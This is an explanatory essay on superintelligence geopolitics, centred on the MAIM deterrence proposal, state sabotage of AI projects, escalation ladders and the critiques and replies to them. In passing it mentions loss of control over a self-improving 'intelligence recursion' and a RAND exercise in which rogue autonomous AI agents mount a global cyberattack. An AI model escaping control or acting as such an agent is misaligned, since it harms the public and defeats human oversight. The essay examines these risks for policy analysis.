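|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
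| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Count the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In "The Manhattan Trap", the order of the payoffs matters rather than their size. After the third step, the paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the case for restraint is still very weak, because a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. Holding back becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only at the last step, when the paper raises the value of joint restraint. Part of the increase comes from benefits such as shared safety research and rules against misuse. The paper also counts the extra time that deterrence might provide, though it expresses uncertainty about whether states should adopt deterrence.

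In the second step, preventive war is one of the dangers that make a joint race worse. In the third, sabotage, missile strikes and theft make it harder for a leader to get far enough ahead to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader might need a wide lead, such as capability level 30 to its rival's 15, rather than a small one. But if domination is unlikely, rivals have less reason to start a preventive war, so the third step weakens part of the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that fear of domination is enough to motivate one.

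They don't say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government is in that position, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. In mid-2025 they thought the race had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published the weights of advanced models.

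More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues took much the same view. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which interest groups exaggerated foreign threats. American policy has also been inconsistent, because the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the two countries are not yet committed to racing each other, and the United States could still avoid provoking such a race.

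Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States might lose a race. They object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States finish, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack, but they describe another path to war that doesn't require anyone to be close to a decisive advantage. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a cyberattack may secretly weaken a state, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

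They are also more doubtful about a lasting ban, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research, even if only one side does it, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing safety research would make accidents less likely and might show goodwill, but it would do less to reassure a rival that mainly fears domination.

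## March 2025: the proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treated the danger of attack as a reason for states not to race. Three months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states use the same danger to deter each other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every state expects its rivals to disable any project that aims at AI dominance, so no state attempts one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI.

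Deterrence is one part of their strategy. Under nonproliferation, they want governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under competitiveness, they recommend making AI chips and drones at home, attracting foreign AI scientists and setting legal rules for AI agents.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents its whole strategy as a middle course between unrestricted acceleration and a pause. It compares a pause to the Baruch Plan and its own approach to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but lets countries run power stations.

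### From vulnerability to deterrence

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the dilemma that the argument starts with. A state that builds superintelligence can use it against rivals if it keeps control, but if it loses control, the AI may threaten every state, including the one that built it. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

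The paper next argues that a project of this kind is easier to disable than to protect. A state might try to bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues think construction would then take three to five times as long, adding several years, and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a giant computer underground is difficult, and the owner could hardly enlarge the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, recruit insiders, hack the finished computer, or threaten something else the owner valued.

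The owner can expect an attack if any capable rival finds the project intolerable. If three rivals each have an even chance of acting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5%. A rival does not need to be in the race. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave the example of Vladimir Putin in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME the week the paper was released. Putin has little chance of getting the technology first, but they expected him to react much as Xi Jinping would.

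If all states understand this, none should bid for dominance, since it would expect to lose the project it was funding. A shared understanding of the situation is enough, without a treaty. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, adds the condition that the United States must back down once China has attacked or credibly threatened to, rather than risk a world war. If the United States carried on and retaliated instead, the same vulnerability would lead to war.

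Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count such a stalemate as racing. Racers try to slow their rivals, but under mutual deterrence each side also slows its own work.

### What could follow from an American project

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the argument to the proposed American Manhattan Project for superintelligence by drawing a tree of its possible outcomes. The tree branches on whether the project outpaces China and whether a rival "maims", or disables, it. If the project survives, the Americans may lose control of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that improves AI. If they keep control, the recursion may still fail to produce a superintelligence or a "superweapon", such as a missile shield good enough to defeat a nuclear attack.

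They trace one example path through the tree. The project outpaces China, nobody sabotages it and the Americans keep control, but they get neither a superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, so the United States has antagonized China for little gain. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome is the death of everyone.

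The tree has no probabilities, but invented ones show how it leads to such a pessimistic conclusion. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of succeeding at each of five steps: outpacing China, escaping attack, keeping control, reaching superintelligence and turning it into a superweapon. It then has about a 17% chance of dominance and a 15% chance of losing control of the recursion. In more than two-thirds of cases, it has alarmed its rivals without gaining dominance. A supporter of the project would presumably put the odds higher. At 90% for each step, the chance of dominance is 59% and the chance of losing control is 8%. The steps aren't independent, though, and a project that far outpaces China is probably more likely to attract an attack.

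### A description or a recommendation?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that MAIM is the default situation and that states should maintain it. Delaney notes that some replies to the paper confused these claims with each other. A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone might expect states to sabotage each other's projects and think this would be a disaster, or might welcome mutual deterrence but doubt that it will arise.

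Hendrycks and colleagues are not consistent about whether MAIM already exists. They say in the abstract that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing the leading AI powers, but in the appendix they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist", and they were equally cautious in TIME. Hendrycks was more cautious still in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), an interview for the Lawfare podcast. He said he was describing where the world might be later, and doubted that China was paying attention to the idea yet.

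These statements are consistent if "already" refers only to vulnerability. In 2025 the great powers could damage each other's AI projects, and they needed no agreement to do so. But a threat cannot deter anyone until someone has thought of it, and according to the paper, each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it and know that the other knows it. By that standard, MAIM was a forecast in March 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) more cautiously describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, of which MAIM is one version, as a possible default if sabotage turns out to be easy enough.

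The recommendation is also stronger in some places than in others. In a list of frequently asked questions, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare their work with that of Cold War analysts of mutual assured destruction (MAD), who were not calling for nuclear war. However, they want governments to prepare to carry out such attacks and to let rivals know it. In TIME they wrote that the United States must make clear that any rival project aimed at superintelligence will provoke retaliation. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to put it into practice.

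Hendrycks told Lawfare that he wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when officials began to take AI seriously. He thought this might happen within months, because models trained to reason were improving fast. China had also nearly caught up, so a plan that relied on a long American lead no longer looked sound. After visiting Washington the week before, he said the national-security officials who followed AI had received the paper well, though this was his own impression and the proposal was only two weeks old.

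In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he said competitive pressure largely determined what AI companies did, whatever their leaders' personalities. He assumed they would move as fast as they could, and advised people worried about AI to put pressure on governments rather than companies. MAIM is therefore a theory about states, even though most of the projects it puts at risk belong to companies.

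### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example for AI that marks thresholds for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic attack. The last column below is inferred from the kind of action and does not come from the paper.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the victim probably knows |
|---|---|---|
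| Espionage | Spies on the developers and their facilities | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights or secretly disrupts training | That something has gone wrong, perhaps |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply | That someone has attacked it |
| Kinetic attack | Physically damages a data centre or power plant | That someone has used armed force |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens other assets | Who its enemy is |

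MIRI's *Refining MAIM* gives two reasons to escalate gradually. Doing so gives the state under attack a chance to back down before the damage grows. The attacker may also be unsure whether mild measures will work, and can find out only by trying them.

Theft seems out of place beside sabotage, since it does not set the owner back. It makes sense for a state that fears domination by a rival, but it does not help a state that fears loss of control over AI. It could even increase that risk by adding another project that might go wrong.

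The steps also differ in how well they serve as warnings. If a training run fails and its owner blames ordinary faults, the attacker has gained time but has not warned anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues value secrecy because a hidden attack causes less diplomatic damage, but only an attack that the victim recognises, or a threat made in advance, can discourage the next attempt.

### Keeping the standoff stable

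Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to work to keep MAIM stable, as the superpowers did with deterrence in the Cold War. They recommend that AI powers agree on a ladder of escalation, so that a government that discovers a cyberattack on a data centre does not mistake it for the start of a general war. They also want to stop chip smuggling, because a clear threat is of little use against an extremist group that does not care about the consequences.

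States also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects "AGI" as a threshold because people define it differently, and because an AI might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, names the intelligence recursion as the activity to deter. This excludes research in which AI only assists people. The paper would leave the exact limit somewhat ambiguous and let governments clarify it in continuing talks.

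Only some dangerous AI capabilities give a superpower a reason for sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI with expert knowledge of viruses would mainly help terrorists, so the superpowers should work together to contain it. AI that could find a rival's nuclear submarines would be a much better reason to attack.

The paper urges states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they will not have to use missiles. Its appendix suggests measuring this ability by counting the critical software flaws, still unknown to the defenders, that a state could use against a major project. Like Japan in 1904, a government could not prove its strength without undermining it, because the target could fix any flaw that was revealed. Deterrence would therefore have to depend on a general reputation for cyber skill, perhaps helped by an occasional visible attack.

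**Remote sites.** Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centres far from large cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War, so that an attack would not endanger a city. Hendrycks said in the Lawfare interview that attacking a power plant that also served a city would be far more provocative than attacking one that served only the data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that countries leave their AI projects open to attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country with a good missile shield could strike first and then block its weakened enemy's retaliation, so both countries were safer if neither had one. A fortified data centre would be destabilising in a similar way. Its owner could use it to complete a superintelligence without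 interference, so rivals would have a reason to attack while it was being built. Hendrycks and colleagues think even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm, and suggest formal understandings against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

By the same reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend only limited cybersecurity. They want American laboratories to be secure against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees but, unlike Aschenbrenner, they think protection against a superpower is implausible and unwise. Such protection could take years of extreme effort. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive much of the companies' talent abroad.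 Rivals would also be more likely to fear a project they could no longer see into.

Most data centres run products that threaten no government, but an attacker that could not tell them from dangerous projects might damage many of them to be safe. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and a state with nothing to hide would have a reason to agree. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

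To avoid the problem, raised by Coe and Vaynman, of inspectors who see too much, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a new destabilising model. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Each side would first have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with the AI.

**Joint off-switches.** The paper pairs spying and sabotage, which a state does alone, with cooperative alternatives. Verification would replace spying, and an off-switch under joint control would replace sabotage, so a state could halt a project without breaking into it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that countries could reduce their AI capabilities and infrastructure, so that any of them would need longer to break out of the standoff.

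### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. In their conclusion, ordinary AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, and national leaders see more to gain from trade and better relations. States could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated agreement to share the benefits, which would eventually produce a superintelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion, and they accept the delay.

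MAIM differs from the agreements that Katzke and Futerman or MIRI had in mind. It allows ordinary AI to keep improving, and its proponents expect superintelligence to arrive eventually. Hendrycks and Khoja say it needs to last only "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can better verify.

The conclusion does not say who would supervise the recursion or how states would divide the benefits. A harder difficulty is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. While every state can disable every project, the weaker states need not trust the strongest, because they can stop it if it breaks its word. They could lose that protection if one partner gained control of a finished superintelligence and used it to defend itself. A joint off-switch would solve the commitment problem only if it still worked on the finished system. Otherwise, the states would have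 to choose between trust and attack at the end of the standoff, just as they did at the beginning.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that there were many differences. Some of them affect how the deterrent works:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other's cities and society | The other's AI project |
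| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it must observe | A nuclear attack | The progress of AI research |
| Who must identify the attacker | The victim, before it retaliates | Nobody |
| What would undermine deterrence | Missile defences | Hardened AI projects |
| How long deterrence must last | Indefinitely | Some years |

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), MAD exists when each side recognises that both have an assured second strike, the ability to do unacceptable damage in retaliation for a nuclear attack. This led the United States and the Soviet Union to give pre-emption a smaller role in their nuclear war plans. MAIM, by contrast, relies on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and say that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution.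 A state may give up a project that somebody will probably disable, even if it would never learn who. The original paper is less clear about this, since according to its conclusion, bids for dominance will meet a "retaliatory response".

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much a second strike matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to mount and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

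(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Let I be 1 and D be 100. If the strike is 90% likely to succeed, a prize of about 12 justifies it. At 50% the prize must exceed 102, and at 10% it must exceed 910. A secure second strike pushes π towards zero, and then no realistic prize is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a follower in the AI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because a rival with an AGI under its control would dominate it completely. Under MAIM, the follower responds earlier, while it can still act.

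Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM adds a second shared vulnerability to MAD rather than replacing it. An attack on an AI project leaves the victim's nuclear weapons in place, so the saboteur has to consider nuclear retaliation, especially if it uses missiles. This makes the upper steps of the ladder less believable as threats than the lower ones.

The other large difference is how easily governments can observe the threat. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Governments can hardly overlook a nuclear explosion. Under MAIM, they have to judge from outside whether a research project is about to become dangerous, and they must get this right before it does.

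### Denying success and punishing an attempt

A government can deter an opponent from attempting something by threatening to hurt it if it tries (punishment) or by convincing it that the attempt will fail (denial). MAD works by punishment. Retaliation would not have saved the cities of the country attacked first, but the prospect of it made attacking a bad choice. MAIM works mainly by denial, because the saboteur aims to stop the project from succeeding.

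Denial is easier to threaten credibly than retaliation. A government that has just lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's, so MAD requires the enemy to believe that the government would retaliate anyway. Disabling an unfinished AI project removes a danger to the government that does it, which gives that government an obvious reason to carry out the threat, provided that the victim's response would not be worse than the danger.

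But if a state loses little when its project fails, denial has to work nearly every time to deter it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If its rivals can only disable the project, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If they would also do the state 50 units of further harm whenever they disabled the project, the threshold falls to 60%. Critics have since questioned whether denial alone would stop a determined state.

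The top of the escalation ladder does include punishment. MIRI notes that an attacker moves from denial to punishment when it broadens hostilities and threatens assets unrelated to AI. This increases what a state risks by pursuing the project, but it also brings back the credibility problem of MAD, because the attacker would have to start a wider conflict with a nuclear power, and bombing those assets would not in itself stop the project.

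## 2025 to 2026: would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, RAND published a critical commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Critiques by Wildeford and Delaney and by David Abecassis of MIRI followed in April. The critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would persuade a country not to try to build superintelligence, though few of them deny that a rival government might want to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them in September 2025.

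Abecassis organises his critique around seven conditions, which he draws partly from earlier work on deterrence by Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics. A threat deters a state from taking some action if:

- the state can't take the action without crossing a red line, the point at which its rival would respond
- the rival can tell when the state crosses the line
- the rival can explain clearly where the line is
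- the state believes that the rival is able to carry out the threat
- the state believes that the rival is willing to do so
- the threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain
- the state takes costs and benefits into account when it decides

He regards the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor as MAIM's main defect.

### Could a rival see the danger coming?

Governments can count a rival's chips and photograph its data centres. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that these signs can mislead because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less to build than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

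Spies inside a laboratory might not do much better. Abecassis notes that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, when people train it further or connect it to better tools.

Arnold worries that the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, or it might overlook a new kind of model until it was too late. China would also have a reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower, since this could protect it from sabotage.

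False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence agencies were good at their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that the agencies recognise 90% of these but mistake 10% of the others for bids. Only about a third of their alarms would then concern a real bid. To raise that share to 70%, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 2%.

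Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and most laboratories have lax security. Under MAIM, a state could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

Abecassis finds this circular. The state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack a rival that has crossed it. It could threaten something else the rival values, but he thinks states would resist such blackmail and that the resulting inspections would be hard to trust.

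Ordinary espionage may get around part of this problem, though probably not equally for both countries. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although Chinese companies reveal some of their progress by publishing their models. If he is right, China could make a better-informed threat than the United States, and MAIM would restrain American projects more than Chinese ones.

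### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, but AI takes over research a little at a time. If AI tools raised researchers' productivity by 10% every quarter, it would more than triple in three years, though no quarter would look very different from the last. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", in which a state takes steps so small that none seems worth a war.

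A fully automated laboratory would be easier to recognise, but Abecassis thinks a rival that waited for one would have almost no time left to act. It might take very little further work to turn an AI that writes software on its own into a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible would not help much, because they come from general progress. A company that trains a better programming model for its customers also gets a better AI researcher. So he would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

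Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect what people do. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out exactly what would count. Similarly, Delaney notes in a review of the debate for IAPS that Russia does not know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, but that the uncertainty probably makes it more cautious.

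Vague threats work best when the other side can easily avoid anything that might provoke an attack. A country loses little by leaving another country's power grid alone. But an AI company earns money from every improvement to its models, and its government may believe that a rival is making the same improvements. Neither would want to stop well short of a limit that nobody had defined. If talks failed to make the limits clear, Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on early, mild sabotage to show that a state had gone too far. This could work only if the state understood which of its activities had provoked the sabotage.

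### What if sabotage only causes delay?

Rehman and colleagues object that a state has little reason to stop its project to avoid sabotage, especially if the sabotage might fail. Stopping means losing the project, which is also the result of successful sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. By his account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An AI project that lost 11% of its chips would need about thirteen and a half months to do a year's worth of computing.

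He also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits this is a limited sample, and the people who run such exercises decide how much damage an attack does.

But a follower may need only a delay. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months would have erased their lead, as long as they did not do the same to China. This would satisfy a Chinese government that feared domination, because it could then build superintelligence at the same time as the United States. But a government that feared losing control of the technology would gain only six months to find a better solution.

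Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to be deterred. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have strong evidence that its intentions were hostile, and could consider what the essay calls "sober next steps".

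This claim is more modest than the original one, that no state would dare to try for dominance. The essay does say that in practice a state facing such a robust response would hold back. But the reply to Rehman and colleagues covers the case in which it doesn't, where MAIM serves to slow the project and learn about its owner. The essay also doesn't specify the "next steps". If they include war, much of the deterrence would come from the threat of war, which again raises the doubt about whether anyone would believe that threat.

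The size of the potential payoff makes deterrence harder still, according to *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post models a game in which a state can develop AI cautiously, race to superintelligence or attack its rival's project. A racer may win an infinite payoff, so racing always beats caution, and mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium.

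This argument depends almost entirely on the infinite payoff. Any chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss, so the same reasoning would recommend a nuclear first strike with a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything. But the post treats nuclear deterrence as stable, because it assigns nuclear war only finite payoffs.

A weaker version still holds if the prize is merely very large. In the earlier example, sabotage had to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter a state that valued dominance at 100. If dominance is worth 1,000, that threshold rises to 99%. Adding 50 units of punishment lowered the original threshold to 60%, but it lowers the new one only to about 94%. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might still refuse a gamble that looked good on average, but that fear or ambition could make them accept more risk than usual.

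### Moving, burying and spreading out the computers

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could also try to protect its project from attack by putting data centres underground, rebuilding those it lost, or training a model across many sites. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the view of RAND's critics that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

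Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the projects of 2025 would have taken so much time and effort that their owners risked falling behind. The best chips also came from supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Delaney adds that an attacker might get some of the same effect by making the owner doubt that its model was still sound. A government would hesitate to use such a model in its armed forces.

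The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Attacking a few sites might be enough to stop one training run, but stopping a country's AI development would require attacking every data centre that could take over the work. The effect of a strike therefore depends on the owner's spare capacity. If a strike destroyed the data centre where training was under way, a government that could take over nine others of similar size would lose a tenth of its computing power and any work it had not backed up.

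Sabotage gets harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and progress in distributed training to make giant data centres unnecessary eventually. They conclude that deterrence might slow AI down for a while but could not permanently halt it. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only for "some years", so the disagreement is mostly about how long deterrence could delay AI.

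RAND researchers have also proposed the opposite policy on hardening. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that nobody could hope to destroy them in a single attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI sector, as well as ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

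Mazarr's argument depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no state can dominate the others all at once. If he is right, a country that leaves its data centres open to attack takes a risk for no benefit. But if AI progress can suddenly speed up enough to give one state a decisive advantage, its rivals may see dispersal and fortification as preparation for gaining that advantage. Mazarr acknowledges that such beliefs could lead governments to attack, but he finds little sign so far that American or Chinese officials hold them.

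### Who did it?

A state hit by a nuclear missile can usually find out who fired it. Wildeford and Delaney think AI could make cyberattacks much harder to trace, for example by imitating another country's programming style. They also imagine an attack by autonomous AI agents with no clear owner. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a central difficulty, because the participants needed to know who was responsible before they could settle on an international response.

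Hendrycks and Khoja hold that MAIM does not need attribution. More generally, they object to judging it by the conditions for MAD. They note that MAD itself has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

Attribution matters after an attack, even if it may not matter when a state decides whether to start a project. A government that has lost its leading project might blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has less chance of competing. If Russia attacked and the United States blamed China, an operation meant to preserve the balance of power could start a war between the two leading AI states.

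An attacker that identifies itself to warn its victim loses the protection from retaliation that made sabotage attractive. It could state its objections in advance and then deny each operation, but this would work only if the victim were willing to go along with the denials.

### Would a nuclear power believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state threatened with sabotage could also deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. A Chinese government considering sabotage might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

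Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that ambiguous threats work, but the example supports their critics at least as well. If fear of nuclear retaliation has protected American power stations from foreign hackers, it might also protect American data centres, which MAIM requires to be vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a state facing permanent domination would accept risks it would never take to cause a blackout. This is plausible, but it means the threat becomes believable only when the attacker is desperate, and by then the project may be nearly finished.

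Governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney think this would have to change before states took MAIM seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject the RAND critics' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. But a government would also have to persuade its rival of this, and American leaders who believed they were building a commercial product or defending democracy would not see a Chinese attack as self-defence.

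Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence.

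His numbers also imply about a 17% chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States does not back down. On these figures, sabotage leads to a confrontation twice for every three times it leads to American restraint, so anyone relying on MAIM should consider both outcomes. The estimates are personal judgements, and he recognises that they depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

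Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might try to escape MAIM by promising massive retaliation against any attack on its AI projects, fortifying those projects and keeping rivals guessing about their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The promise would have its own credibility problem, since keeping it would require a president to start a major war over damaged computers.

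### Would states attack too early?

Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr). Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that it might misread them and that it might lose the chance to respond if it waited. Arnold describes how this could get worse. A government close to superintelligence expects its rival to attack, so it considers attacking first. The rival knows this and has a reason to act even sooner.

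Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. A superpower with a secure second strike could wait and check whether a warning was real. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may face a superintelligence that can block its attack.

Whether a government waits depends partly on how likely it is to lose the chance to sabotage a rival and how much harm it would suffer from doing so. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival project is a bid for dominance, and it will know for certain in a month. The rival's dominance would do it 100 units of harm. Sabotage would work if carried out in time, but retaliation and lost trade would do the attacker 10 units of harm. Attacking now is better than waiting if the chance of losing the opportunity within the month is more than about 26%. If sabotage would do the attacker 20 units of harm, that chance has to exceed about 58%.

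MAIM's safeguards therefore have mixed effects. Inspections would help a government learn the truth before its opportunity to attack disappeared, and an agreement not to fortify data centres would keep that opportunity open for longer. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend remote data centres and better cyber weapons so that attacks do less damage. These would give a government less to lose by attacking early, and so make an early attack more tempting. There might then be more attacks, each less dangerous.

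Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. Without agreed limits and inspections, frightened governments would still consider attacking, and would have fewer alternatives. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a full preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. On this view, MAIM should be compared with a race in which nobody has prepared for sabotage.

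Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make that comparison and can't say which carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They also fear that a government that didn't understand the threat could cross a line unintentionally. The forum proposal *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* aims to formalise the arrangement by building a version of MAIM into an international organisation that controls computing power. States would first have to agree to set up the organisation, and states that could agree on that might not need much deterrence.

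The proposal's effect depends largely on which parts governments adopt. A state can improve its cyber weapons alone and in secret, but inspections and limits on fortification need a rival's consent. If governments improve their weapons first, they will have the means to attack early without the safeguards that were supposed to make them wait.

### Does stronger AI help the saboteur or the defender?

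When Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, they assumed that a capable state could break into almost any AI project. AI systems became much stronger at cyber operations in 2026. The evidence includes test results from the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's designation of its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cyber capability. This makes cyber sabotage look more feasible, but the victim would have such systems too.

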